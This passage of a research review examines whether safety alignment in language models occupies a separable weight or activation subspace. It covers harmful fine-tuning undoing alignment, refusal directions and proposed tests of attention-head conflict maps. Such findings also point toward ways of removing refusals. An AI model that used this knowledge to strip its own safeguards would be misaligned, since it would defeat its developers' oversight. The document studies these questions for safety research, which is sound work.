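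Two benchmarks tested whether a general loss of ability or over-refusal could explain these results. In two Qwen models, MMLU scores stayed within about a point across all projections, and the models refused only 3 to 6 percent of harmless XSTest prompts.

#### Limits of the subspace experiments

Alignment teaches a model to follow instructions as well as to refuse, so its main directions are probably useful for many tasks. Ponkshe and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by training two pretrained models only on safe responses. But this hardly made the models safe. Their harmfulness ratings fell only from 4.13 to 3.41 and from 4.27 to 3.54. Both models also scored below 4 percent on mathematics before the later fine-tuning. These results make them poor subjects for testing whether safety and utility can be separated.

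Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of different updates. Harmful training undoes alignment, so a shared safety subspace should make the harmful and alignment updates especially similar. But the harmful update was more similar to the mathematics update. This is some evidence against a safety subspace, though the harmful and mathematics updates also had more similar origins. Both came from briefly training the same aligned model with the same settings, whereas the model's developers had produced the alignment update separately.

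In the models' activations, two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently share more directions with each other than with mathematics prompts. A refusal direction like the one Arditi and colleagues found could still exist, because two groups of prompts can vary along the same hundreds of directions but have very different averages along one of them. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a single direction can control refusals in a particular model. They reject the stronger claim that a stable subspace encodes safety alone and that developers could therefore edit or protect it without affecting utility.

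Their results also concern subspaces taken from earlier updates, so they aren't evidence against null-space methods, which choose directions from the inputs of ordinary tasks.

### Applying these tests to attention heads

A group of heads is also a kind of subspace, but Ponkshe and colleagues didn't examine subspaces of this kind. In a query matrix, each head has its own set of outputs, and freezing the head means leaving those outputs unchanged. The main alignment directions usually mix outputs from many heads. Suppose two heads have one output each and the top direction gives them equal weight. An update of (1, 0) changes only the first head, but its projection onto that direction is (0.5, 0.5), which changes both. An experiment that mixes heads in this way can't show whether one head is safer to train than another. Ponkshe and colleagues also repeated the projections for single layers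 of one small model, and the projections didn't separate safety from learning in any layer.

Li and colleagues didn't test attention heads as components either. Heads might give more stable results than single weights, because a head's score combines information from hundreds of thousands of weights, so random errors partly cancel. But CAST's results are sensitive to the calibration questions, which is a reason to check whether results for heads are stable.

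The test would be simple to run on conflict maps. Researchers could score one model's heads with ten sets of harmful requests, keeping the utility questions fixed, and compare the quarter of heads with the highest conflict scores from each set. They could then fix the harmful requests and vary the utility questions, including some that require written mathematics. Repeated samples from a single dataset would show how much disagreement comes from noise alone.

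Two random quarters of Llama's 1,024 heads would share 64 heads on average and cover 448 between them, so the overlap expected by chance is about 0.14. If two maps shared 192 of their 256 high-conflict heads, the overlap would be 0.6. Cai and colleagues could make this comparison without new experiments, because they already have three sets of scores for Llama, each based on different utility questions.

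Running ten new sets of 100 harmful requests on Llama would take about a week on one GPU, or far less time with scores based only on gradients.

Agreement between maps would show that the scores are reliable, but the scores could still be measuring answer format. Researchers would therefore also need to safety-tune the heads that every map rates as low-conflict, and compare the result with tuning a random group of the same size to the same level of safety. The utility tests should include abilities not used in the scoring.
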